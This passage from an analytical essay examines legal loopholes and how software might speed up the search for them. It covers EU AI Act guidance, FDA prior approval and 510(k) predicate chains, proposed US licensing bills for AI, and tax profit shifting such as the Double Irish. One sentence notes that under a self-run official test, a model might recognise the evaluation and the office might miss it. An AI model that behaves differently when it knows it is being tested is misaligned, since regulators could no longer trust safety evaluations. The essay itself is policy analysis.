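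The Commission has also used guidance to fill gaps. A company might split a recruitment system into one program that scores applicants and another that ranks the scores, then claim that neither makes an important decision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would treat the two programs as a single system to prevent circumvention. The guidelines would not bind a court, however.

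The draft guidelines were also late. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, 15 weeks after its deadline of 2 February. One official had said that it needed more time to provide legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. Meanwhile, the legislature amended the act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes a package, applicable from 27 July, that postponed the duties on high-risk systems and banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission had proposed the package in November 2025, so the legislature needed about eight months. A regulator with delegated power may be faster than a legislature, but only if it has the staff and is willing to act before it is certain.

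### Objections and safeguards

The democratic objection to letting officials fill the gaps is that voters can't remove them, as they can legislators. It also applies to judges, especially US federal judges, who serve for life. A legislature can keep more control by stating what it has delegated and reserving a veto. When the Commission adopts a delegated act under the AI Act, the European Parliament or the member states' governments normally have three months to block it, and can extend this by another three. They can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts. These checks protect democratic control, but even an urgent change to the threshold would take months, and a company could plan a training run to finish before the change took effect.

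A regulator that can change its rules quickly also gives people less notice of what the law requires. As with microdirectives, applying each change only to later conduct would protect honest companies, but it would also protect anyone who had already used a loophole.

The most serious objection is that officials may use flexible powers arbitrarily. Pistor and Xu set this aside because they assume that legislatures, courts and regulators all pursue the public good. In a later paper, Pistor argues that governments tend to suspend the full force of law in financial crises, when enforcing every commitment would destroy the system, and that who is rescued then depends on power. If she is right, flexible law may favour those who matter most to the system, which in tax or AI would probably be the largest companies.

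Pistor and Xu also list checks on agencies described by James Landis, an early American securities regulator. Agencies work in a narrow field and employ professionals. They must produce facts to support their orders, keep their tribunals independent and submit to court review. Political control can weaken some of these checks. In June 2026, the Supreme Court allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. In KPCW's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026), the Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo says that policy already swings between administrations and expects larger swings. A company facing an unfavourable rule would then have more reason to delay until the next president takes office.

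Another safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends a power or rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A busy legislature will often do nothing, so if a regulator issues 40 emergency rules in a year and each expires unless the legislature confirms it, many gaps will reopen just because nobody found time for a vote. Companies could keep their schemes ready for when the rules expire. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission's delegated power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments object. This prevents the power from lapsing through inaction, but it may also let the power outlast the reasons for granting it.

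Britain tried a stricter limit in 1948, when Parliament let the Department of Trade change the statutory disclosure rules but not "render more onerous the requirements". The department could relax the rules for everyone but could not add a requirement to stop a new kind of fraud. According to Pistor and Xu, it never became an active regulator and generally acted only when it suspected fraud or misconduct that had already done damage.

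## Forbidding by default through licences and prior approval

Most laws allow whatever they do not forbid, including things lawmakers failed to foresee. Prior approval forbids an activity until an authority agrees to it, even if the rules never mention that activity. A company that invents a medicine no lawmaker imagined still may not sell it until a regulator has examined it. Under such a system, English share promoters would have had to satisfy the Department of Trade before taking anyone's money.

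This reversal changes what a search for loopholes is worth. A taxpayer can use a plan as soon as she finds it and hope that nobody audits her, but an applicant earns nothing until an official approves the plan. The hit rate in the earlier calculation becomes the rate at which officials approve things they should refuse. If they wrongly approve 5 per cent of harmful products, and each is worth $10 million to its seller, an application is worth $500,000 on average. Applying with a harmful product therefore loses money on average if an application costs $1 million to prepare, but becomes worthwhile if AI cuts that cost to $50,000. A seller who submitted 20 versions would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one approved if officials judged each version afresh, and a lower chance if they remembered the earlier refusals.

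An actor looking for loopholes would usually prefer to avoid the approval process. It can argue that its product falls outside the definition of what needs approval or qualifies for an exemption. If it must apply, it can choose the evidence the approver sees.

A government could not approve every contract in advance for tax purposes, but it could require approval for a few reliefs that people often abuse. If Sunil Patel had needed permission before his businesses deducted their insurance premiums, an official could have compared the premiums with the price of his commercial policies before he saved any tax.

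### A drug regulator for finance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) proposes a similar agency that would have to approve new financial products before firms could sell them. The agency would judge whether people were likely to use a product more for insurance or for gambling. If the answer was unclear, it could consider other effects, such as whether the product helped capital reach its best use.

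The test revives an old common-law doctrine that a person needed an "insurable interest", meaning something to lose, to take out insurance. CLUCERF, an economic forecasting centre at a Californian university, gives life insurance as an example. Posner and Weyl's agency would have approved a policy a breadwinner buys on his own life, but not one he buys on a third party's.

Suppose a bank designs a contract that pays out when a region gets too little rain. It forecasts that farmers will buy $60 million of these contracts and speculators with no crops will buy $40 million, so the contract passes. Two years later the farmers still hold $60 million, but speculators hold $240 million. The agency had to rely on the bank's forecast, and the bank knew its customers best but had a reason to exaggerate the farmers' share. Software could also write a persuasive market study for the bank. The agency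 could reduce this problem by approving the contract for two years and then checking who had bought it.

According to CLUCERF, existing products would stay on the market, as older drugs did when drug regulation began. A bank would therefore gain by making a new bet look like an existing contract.

Cochrane (2012), in *FDA for Financial Innovation*, called Posner and Weyl's proposal "a terrible idea". He agreed that some financial products need regulation or even a ban, but thought they had missed the dangerous ones, so he doubted that such an agency was the right structure. Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* argues that an agency set up in 1998 would not have stopped the financial crisis, because few people then understood the risk building up in subprime mortgages. This objection is persuasive, because a mortgage lets a family buy a house, and a test that looks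 for gambling might well have passed it. An approver can refuse a product only for problems its test can detect, although it at least examines the product before anyone buys it.

### Ingredients that companies clear for themselves

American food law shows how an exemption can affect a system of prior approval. In 1958, Congress required the FDA to review and approve "food additives" before companies used them, but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognised as safe (GRAS). Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Voluntary to Mandatory* that people originally understood this exemption to cover ordinary ingredients such as vinegar and flour.

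A substance that is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) is not legally a "food additive", so the duty to get approval doesn't apply to it, as Haynes Boone's *Your Review and Input Is Needed* (2026) explains. A company can decide for itself that experts would consider its ingredient safe, then start selling it. Since 1997 the FDA has invited companies to notify it of such decisions, and by March 2025 it had accepted more than 1,200 notices for human food. But by 2011 at least 1,000 substances had entered the food supply without any notice to the FDA or public disclosure of the safety evidence.

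Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the US health secretary, said in 2025 that the GRAS category treats any new chemical as "innocent until proven guilty", according to JD Supra's *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*. He accurately described a default that Congress had meant to reverse. In August 2026, the FDA proposed a rule that would require companies to notify it of every GRAS decision, with seven exceptions, and accepted comments until 9 December.

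The proposed rule would not restore prior approval. Reynolds and colleagues stress that a company could sell an ingredient before sending the notice and while the FDA considered it. The notice would have to explain why the company considers the ingredient safe, but need not include the underlying data. The rule would create no new penalty, but the FDA would treat a missing notice as a reason to examine the ingredient sooner, and could then use its existing powers to seize food or seek an injunction.

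The proposal is therefore closer to a mandatory disclosure duty for tax schemes. Under it, the FDA would learn what companies are putting in food, which is an improvement on the present system, but companies could also search the proposal's exceptions for loopholes. One exception covers any substance for which the FDA has already written that it has no questions, unless the new version is "significantly different". A company could use software to find the earlier notice that most resembles its new ingredient. The FDA also exempts some packaging chemicals because people consume very little of them, and the proposal would extend this exemption to substances added directly to food, according to Steptoe's *US Food and Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule* (2026). If officials judged each use separately, a company could divide one large use into several small ones.

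Even this modest reform may not survive in court. The FDA used to say that it could not make notices mandatory without an act of Congress, and after *Loper Bright* judges need not accept its new reading of the law. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026) adds that the proposal reverses the FDA's long-standing view that mandatory notices would take up too much of its resources. The acting head of the FDA has acknowledged that full prior approval would need legislation. Members of Congress have proposed several such bills, including one from Senate Democrats that would make the FDA review every GRAS additive.

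### Devices that resemble earlier devices

In the United States, the riskiest new medical devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. Most others reach the market through a route called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai and Mordaunt, 2021) describes this route as faster and cheaper than De Novo review, which is for new devices of low or medium risk that have no predicate.

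A device that the FDA clears in this way can serve as the predicate for the next one, so devices form chains. Suppose each new surgical mesh is 5 per cent stiffer than its predicate. After 20 steps, the mesh is about 2.7 times as stiff as the first, although no reviewer saw a difference of more than 5 per cent. Researchers call this "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, names it as one cause of well-known failures of hip implants and surgical meshes. It also lists the use of recalled devices as predicates among the concerns about this route.

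*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced these chains and found 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. One of them, Mersilene, has 183 descendants and was on the market before Congress created the present system in 1976. Two of the 11 were too old to have any safety information on the FDA's website, and six lacked the summary that the law requires. The summaries for the other three mentioned some laboratory testing but gave no details and no clinical data. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence on which hundreds of later devices rest, though the meshes without summaries may have been tested.

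The harm this route does is harder to measure. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017 and found that 97 per cent of those recalled had come through 510(k). But most devices come through 510(k), recalled or not. A device's hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high after full approval as after 510(k) clearance, and its hazard of a high-risk recall was 7.3 times as high. These figures show that many faults appear only once patients are using a device, even after clinical trials. They don't show that careful review makes devices worse, because full approval is meant for the most dangerous devices, such as implants that keep patients alive.

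A more recent and narrower study, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026), found that manufacturers had recalled 197 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023, or 6.2 per cent. Eleven of the recalls were in the most serious class. Neither study compares similar devices that took different routes to market, which would be a fair test of clearing devices by their resemblance to existing ones.

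Pai and Mordaunt note that manufacturers can find it difficult to identify the right predicate. Software would make this much easier. The data that Dhawan and colleagues used include more than 48,000 clearances, and a program could search them for the predicate that would require the least new testing. It could also plan a series of small changes, each close enough to the last to be cleared, that ends in a design the FDA would never have cleared in one step. The FDA could use the same data to compare each new device with the first device in its chain of predicates.

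### What approval costs

Prior approval delays good products as well as bad ones. Suppose companies propose 100 products a year. Five would each do $200 million of harm, and the other 95 would each benefit the public by $5 million a year. If reviewers take a year and stop four of the five harmful products, they prevent $800 million of harm and delay $475 million of benefit. If only two products were harmful and reviewers stopped the same proportion, they would prevent $320 million of harm and delay $490 million of benefit, so the public would be better off without the review. AI that helps companies find profitable but harmful products strengthens the case for requiring approval, while AI that helps them invent good medicines increases the benefit lost to delay.

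The example leaves out products that nobody develops because approval costs too much. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in 1973. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1962, Congress began requiring FDA approval and proof that the drug worked. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the change to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman blamed the law, and estimated that patients lost more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Later researchers compared the United States with Britain, where drug innovation also slowed, and attributed only part of the fall to the law. Because Congress changed the default and the required evidence together, the figures can't separate the effect of requiring approval from the effect of requiring proof that a drug works.

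Requiring approval can also protect established companies. A large firm can spread the cost of an application over many products, while a new firm may have only one product. Exempting existing products, as Posner and Weyl proposed, adds to this advantage because newcomers must pass a test that their rivals' existing products did not.

Regulators reduce the burden of prior approval by sorting products into tiers, as the FDA does with devices, so that low-risk products face little or no review. But a company that can't avoid review altogether will try to qualify for a lighter tier. The FDA's 510(k) route is one such tier, and most of the market now uses it.

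Time limits reduce delay, but their effect depends on what happens when officials miss them. If silence counts as approval, a company has a reason to submit 50,000 pages written by software and wait for the deadline to pass. The limit gives an honest applicant little protection if silence counts as refusal. The FDA's proposed food rule would give officials 180 days to answer a notice, or up to 360 with extensions. Companies would lose little if officials missed the deadline, since they could sell the ingredient anyway.

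Some regulators also offer a sandbox, which lets a firm try a new product on a limited number of customers under supervision before it gets full permission. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. A sandbox produces evidence from real use, which is harder for a firm to slant than a market study. But officials learn little from it about harms that appear only when millions of people use a product, or when many firms use it at once.

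### Licences for advanced AI

By early December 2026, no American law required a licence to develop or release an advanced AI model. In September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. The government can sometimes stop a model without a licensing law. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

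China comes closer to prior approval. Since 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The rules don't apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. Once the EU's postponed duties apply, companies there will have to assess high-risk systems before selling them, but for most uses they will carry out the assessment themselves. They may also decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as they document the decision.

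The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) was the fullest American proposal for reviewing AI models the way regulators review new drugs. It lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the bill was introduced. Developers would have had to test their models with an evaluation designed by a new federal office and submit the results. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review each model, and could have prohibited its release if it posed unmitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

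Members of Congress have since proposed other schemes. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make government testing a condition of release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) covers the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The act would require permission even to develop an advanced model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, that would license AI companies the way the government licenses national banks.

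Other proposals allow AI development by default but let the government intervene. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent organisations to assess developers, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports on a proposed power to order a shutdown. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only a judge could halt a model.

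| Proposal | What the government could do | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill (lapsed) | Prohibit release after a review | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Require government testing before release | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Refuse permission to develop or release | Models that a new department defines as advanced |
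| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Refuse a company's charter and a high-risk system's release | All "AI companies", with Congress deciding for those worth $1 billion or more |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend development | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year |
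| Anthropic's draft | Ask a judge to halt a model | Risks of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from listed causes |

Several of these proposals depend on a threshold for computing power. As with the EU's threshold, a developer could train a model just below it, then make up some of the difference by letting the model reason for longer each time someone uses it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, changing the threshold would require a vote in Congress. The Sanders–Casar bill would let the head of the new department change it, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

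The 2024 Senate bill's definition of "deploy" left another loophole. It meant giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a developer could have kept a dangerous model on its own computers and sold only what the model produced, such as software or drug designs, without a review. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, days before the bill, began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

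The revenue test in that bill looks easy to exploit too. A new system has no revenue from the previous year, so if the law treated each version as a separate system, a company that replaced its model every ten months might never be covered. Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", so a bank or retailer that builds its own models could claim that it isn't one. A developer worth $3 billion might also split into four companies so that an agency, rather than Congress, decided on its charters.

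Developers would also look for favourable evidence. Under the 2024 bill, they would have run the official test themselves, so the office might not have noticed if a model recognised the test. Independent evaluators would help only if developers could not choose lenient ones, the way New Zealand's builders could choose their certifiers. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Even so, an evaluator known for strictness might get fewer clients.

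Anthropic's draft also leaves the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of great harm. A company that wanted to keep a doubtful model running would only need to make the risk look uncertain, and it could use software to produce many technical arguments for that. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

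A licence to develop models, as in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would close the gap for internal use because the developer would need permission before training began. It would also be the hardest kind of licence to administer, since officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. The bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for violations, which could deter a company from training a model in secret, but not from arguing openly that its model isn't "advanced". A developer might also train its model abroad, so the 2024 bill covered any model above the threshold if people in the United States could use it.

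## Profit shifting and the choice of jurisdiction

A developer that trained its model abroad to avoid an American licence would be choosing which country's law applied to it. Multinational companies have done this with their profits for decades. Profit shifting means moving taxable profit to a low-tax country without moving the activity that earns it. A company may not need a loophole in any one country's law, because it can use a gap between the laws of two countries.

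### The Double Irish

The best-known structure of this kind is the Double Irish, which American companies used from the late 1980s until 2020. It relied on a difference between American and Irish rules on tax residence. Under American law, a company's residence depended on where it was registered, while under Irish law, for certain companies, it depended on where the company was run. A company registered in Ireland but run from Bermuda was therefore Irish under American law and foreign under Irish law.

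Suppose an American software group sets up two Irish companies. The first, Holder, is run from Bermuda and buys the right to use the group's software outside America. The second, Seller, is an ordinary Irish company that Holder owns. In one year, Seller sells $100 million of software online to customers in Germany. It spends $10 million on staff and marketing and pays Holder an $80 million royalty, which leaves Seller a profit of $10 million.

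| Country | Legal position | Tax due |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Seller has no office or other fixed place of business there | None |
| Ireland | Seller owes 12.5 per cent of its profit, but Holder is not resident | $1.25 million |
| Bermuda | No tax on company profits at the time | None |
| United States | Holder is a foreign company, so its profit is taxable only when it reaches the American parent | None yet |

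The group pays $1.25 million in tax on $90 million of profit, or about 1.4 per cent. If the American parent had made the sales itself, it would have owed 35 per cent, or $31.5 million.

The United States had a rule that immediately taxed a foreign subsidiary's passive income, such as royalties. Advisers give different reasons why it did not apply. According to The Tax Adviser's *Reports of the Double Irish's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2015), the group could elect to have American tax law ignore Seller as a separate company, so the royalty did not exist for American tax purposes. Heather Self, of the law firm Pinsent Masons, points to an exception for payments between two companies in the same country. Ireland could also have withheld tax from the royalty as it left the country, but Self explains that it did not if its tax authority accepted that the royalty was not Irish income. Some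 groups avoided that question by sending the royalty through a Dutch company.

The group followed each country's law only if its companies charged each other what unrelated companies would, as the arm's length principle requires. But there is rarely a market price for the rights to a unique piece of software. If Holder paid $200 million for rights worth $1 billion, the United States lost the tax on an $800 million gain, and the IRS would have had to prove the true value to recover the tax.

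Ireland's treatment of Apple, which used a variant with one company split into two branches, also turned out to be unlawful. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion from Apple, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the order in 2024. Ireland had broken EU law by issuing tax rulings that gave Apple an advantage states are not allowed to give.

Kleinbard (2011), in *Stateless Income's Challenge to Tax Policy*, called profits like Holder's "stateless income". A group pays tax on this income only in a country that is neither its parent's home nor the place where it earned the money.

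### Finding a replacement

Ireland announced in 2014 that it would close the gap. Companies registered there from 2015 would be Irish residents by default, and the same rule would apply to existing companies after 2020. The Tax Adviser's article, by an adviser at the accounting firm BDO, soon described a way around this. Ireland's tax treaties override its domestic law, and when both treaty countries could claim a company as resident, most of the treaties treat it as resident where its managers run it. A group could therefore move Holder's management from Bermuda to a suitable treaty country to keep Holder from becoming an Irish resident.

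According to the article, such a country needed a low tax rate, a residence test based on management, and little or no tax on royalties. Bahrain, Malta and the United Arab Emirates appeared to meet these conditions. Bahrain's treaty provided for a certificate of residence for a company incorporated "or" managed there, but the Emirates' treaty used "and", so an Irish-registered company might not qualify there. Some American companies used the Maltese version, which became known as the "Single Malt", until Ireland and Malta agreed in 2018 to stop it.

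This search applied three filters to about 70 treaties, and one adviser could do it by hand. The world has more than 3,000 tax treaties. Software that could read them reliably could apply the same filters to all of them and repeat the search whenever a country changed its law.

Boller, Luo and Sun (2024), in *The End of the Double Irish*, found that many groups eventually moved their patents and software rights to Ireland or back to the United States. Ireland had introduced new tax incentives for such assets as it phased out the old structure. Its corporate tax receipts reached €23.8 billion in 2023, about 6 per cent of the American total, although its population is less than 2 per cent of America's. Royalties paid from Ireland to the United States grew from almost nothing to over €114 billion in 2024. American tax revenue did not rise in proportion, partly because a 2017 law gave companies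 a deduction for foreign income from rights they held at home. Closing the Double Irish thus moved profits out of the zero-tax havens, but mostly into countries that had introduced new tax breaks for companies.

Companies also choose countries for their tax treaties, a practice called treaty shopping. *Identification of Conduit Countries and Community Structures in the Withholding Tax Networks* (2018) gives an example in which one country taxes payments to foreign owners at 25 per cent, but a treaty exempts payments to a second country. The second country taxes the money at only 5 per cent when it is paid onward. An owner who receives a $100 million dividend through the second country pays $5 million instead of $25 million.

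Researchers have automated part of this choice. *Location-Sector Analysis of International Profit Shifting on a Multilayer Ownership-Tax Network* (2019) describes a calculation in which every country sends a dividend to every other, with the tax rates on dividends as the cost of each route. The more money that passes through a country, the more attractive it is for treaty shopping. In *Identification of Key Companies for International Profit Shifting* (2019), this measure explained about 20 per cent of the number of conduit companies, which exist to pass money on. The share may be modest because the measure ignores royalties, interest and other things that attract holding companies. The program by Fratrič and colleagues, which rediscovered the Double Irish from coded law, went further by designing whole structures, but only across a few countries. All three are researchers' tools, so they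 show that the search is feasible but not how many companies run one.

### How much profit companies shift

The most cited estimate comes from *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022), which concluded that companies shifted 36 per cent of multinational profits to tax havens in 2015. Multinational profits are those that companies book outside their home country. The paper compared the ratio of profits to wages at foreign and local companies. In Ireland, foreign companies reported profits of about eight times their wage bill, and local companies about half of theirs. If foreign companies in a haven with these ratios paid $10 billion in wages and reported $80 billion in profit, the method would treat $5 billion as normal and $75 billion as shifted.

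Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, updated the figures with the same method.

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit shifted to havens | $616 billion | $822 billion | $1,038 billion |
| Share of all foreign profits | 36 per cent | 34 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Share for American groups | 46 per cent | 51 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Share for other groups | 31 per cent | 27 per cent | 31 per cent |

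Governments lost an estimated $267 billion in tax to profit shifting in 2023, equal to 7.6 per cent of the corporate tax they collected. Ireland received the most shifted profit, at $184 billion, followed by the Netherlands and Singapore.

Other researchers think that such estimates are too high. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, argued that a widely used set of American statistics counts some profits twice. If an Irish company earns $100 million and pays it as a dividend to a Dutch company in the same group, adding the two companies' incomes gives $200 million. The 2023 version of their *Accounting for the Profits of Multinational Enterprises* added that accounting methods can also place income in the wrong country. Altshuler, Boller and Suárez Serrato (2024), in *Turning on the Light*, reported that estimates of the tax the United States loses each year range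 from $10 billion to over $111 billion. When they removed the double counting from American tax returns, measured foreign earnings for 2016 fell by 30 per cent. They still found that profits respond more strongly to tax rates in havens than elsewhere, whereas Blouin and Robinson did not find this in their corrected data.

Gidron and colleagues reply that their estimate uses national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned companies, which do not count profits twice. As a separate check, they cite unusually large payments of royalties, interest and fees into havens, which came to $649 billion in 2015, close to the $616 billion from the first method. This answers the double-counting objection well, but it does not justify the assumption that, without profit shifting, foreign companies would earn the same profit per dollar of wages as local ones. A drug factory with valuable patents may earn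 far more per dollar of wages than a local builder even if it shifts no profit. Gidron and colleagues report that differences in industry, equipment and research spending do not explain the gap.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as profit shifting. Hodge, writing for the Tax Foundation, an American group that generally favours lower taxes, objects to the estimate in *The "Missing Profits of Nations" Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion*. A company that builds a real factory in Ireland because of the country's tax rate has responded to competition between countries, and few people would call that a loophole. The estimated total of shifted profits is therefore uncertain, perhaps by a wide margin. The trend since 2015 is probably more reliable, because the researchers treated every year the same way.

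### The fifteen actions of 2015

The OECD published a plan against profit shifting in 2013 and the final version of its 15 actions in 2015. Only four of the actions were minimum standards that participating countries had to meet, and most of the rest were recommendations.

| Type | Actions | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against mismatches and gaps | 2, 3, 4, 7 | Payments that two countries treat differently, income left in foreign subsidiaries, excessive interest, and avoiding a taxable presence |
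| Standards | 6, 8–10 | Abuse of treaties, and prices within a group |
| Reporting and exchange of information | 5, 12, 13 | Private tax rulings, avoidance schemes, and profits by country |
| Supporting work | 1, 11, 14, 15 | The digital economy, data, disputes between countries, and one treaty to amend many others |

Under the rule in action 2, countries compare how each treats the same payment. Suppose a company deducts a $10 million payment at home, and the recipient's country classifies the payment differently and so does not tax it. The company's country should refuse the deduction. If it doesn't, the recipient's country should tax the payment. Officials need to know only that the two treatments differ, not what the scheme is for. But the rule doesn't cover a payment that a country treats as ordinary income and taxes at zero, so it would not by itself stop a company from paying royalties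 to Bermuda.

Action 6 offered countries a choice between a rule and a standard against treaty shopping. The rule, a limitation on benefits, lists the kinds of company that may use a treaty, such as those with an active business in the country. The Tax Adviser doubted that it would change much, since a group could meet it by hiring some full-time employees or by having a parent on a recognised stock exchange. In the dividend example, the group would save $20 million a year, which would pay for many employees.

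Most countries chose the standard, called the principal purpose test. It lets a country refuse a treaty benefit if it reasonably concludes that obtaining the benefit was one of an arrangement's principal purposes, unless granting it would fit the treaty's object and purpose. As with the British and Canadian general anti-avoidance rules, a company can't pass just by adding a commercial purpose. Hiring employees would not protect it if an official concluded that it hired them to get the treaty benefit.

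An actor searching for loopholes would respond by choosing a country where it already had a reason to be. If ten countries offered similar treaty benefits and a corporate group had a regional office of 300 people in one of them, the group could put its holding company there and argue that it was using its existing staff. Software that compared all ten would find that option first. Courts in different countries may also reach opposite conclusions when they apply the test to the same structure. From 2017, more than 100 countries and territories signed a treaty that added the test to many existing treaties, but the United States did not.

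Action 13 requires groups with revenue of at least €750 million to report their profits, taxes and employees in each country. In the Double Irish example, the entry for Bermuda would show $80 million of profit and hardly any staff. Tax officials would know where to look, but they would still have to show that a price charged within the group was wrong.

The share of profit that groups shifted grew by 0.7 percentage points a year between 1982 and 2015 and then fell by 0.3 points a year, according to Gidron and colleagues. They stress that this doesn't prove the reforms caused the change. American groups accounted for the whole decline after 2018, the year the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and began to tax more foreign income immediately. For groups from other countries, the share was the same in 2023 as in 2015. Gidron and colleagues also cite research finding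 that stricter enforcement of prices within groups mainly created more work for tax professionals.

### A 15 per cent floor

A minimum tax reduces the incentive to shift profits, rather than targeting each method of doing so. A European Commission committee proposed a 30 per cent minimum for the EU in 1992. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum of 15 per cent for groups with revenue of at least €750 million. The first countries applied it in 2024, 11 years after the OECD's plan and nine years after the 15 actions.

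The tax works country by country. The top-up that a group owes for its profit in one country is

(15% − *e*) × (*P* − *X*)

where *e* is the group's effective tax rate there, *P* is its profit and *X* is an exclusion for real activity. Suppose a group earns $100 million in a country with no tax, and the exclusion is $20 million. The top-up is 15 per cent of $80 million, or $12 million. A company with no staff or buildings there would owe $15 million.

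The exclusion is a share of payroll and of physical assets such as buildings and machines. From 2033 it will be 5 per cent of each, so a $20 million exclusion will require $400 million of payroll and assets. Few companies would hire people just to increase the exclusion, since an extra $1 million of payroll would save only $7,500 in top-up tax. They would gain more by changing the location of factories they already planned to build.

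The country where the profit arises can collect the top-up first. If it doesn't, the parent's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A haven that stays at zero therefore gives revenue to other governments without making itself cheaper for these groups, so it has a reason to join. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, notes a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave.

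Those windfalls could mean that the floor works, or that profits have stayed in the havens, which now share the gain. A 15 per cent floor still gives groups a reason to shift profit out of countries with higher rates. Gidron and colleagues' figures end in 2023, before the tax began, so they can't show how groups responded to it. The researchers suggest that the lower shares in 2021 and 2022 might reflect companies preparing for the tax, but the share rose again in 2023.

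Speck also asks whether countries will start to compete through incentives instead. They could, because the rules count as income certain tax credits that a government will pay out in cash. Suppose a country taxes $100 million of profit at 15 per cent and returns $5 million as a credit. If the credit counts as a tax cut, the effective rate is 10 per cent and the group owes a $5 million top-up. If it counts as income, the rate is $15 million on $105 million, or 14.3 per cent, and the top-up is $750,000. According to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026), Ireland lets companies claim back 35 per cent of their research spending and is raising its limits on the research they can outsource.

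The OECD is trying to keep up with such responses by governments. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* describes the OECD's September 2026 package. Under the guidance, a tax generally doesn't count towards the 15 per cent minimum if a country levies it only on groups that would otherwise owe the minimum tax elsewhere and leaves everyone else at zero. Countries will also review one another's laws, and more guidance on discriminatory taxes is due by the end of the year.

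### The exception for American groups

Legal 500's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries had implemented the minimum tax by August 2026. But groups with an American parent have been exempt from parts of it since January. In 2025, Congress considered a retaliatory tax, which critics called the "revenge tax", then dropped it, and the G7 announced the exemption, as Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) explains. The 147 members of the OECD's wider tax forum agreed the details on 5 January 2026, according to Danes's *Pillar Two* (2026).

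For years starting in 2026, neither the parent's country nor third countries may collect a top-up from these groups under the two shared rules. A country can still collect its own top-up on profits within its borders. The full rules still apply for 2024 and 2025, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Other countries may apply for the same treatment, but RSM, another accounting firm, says only the United States qualified at the start. The members will reassess the arrangement by 2029. Ireland's bill to adopt it was still before parliament in late November.

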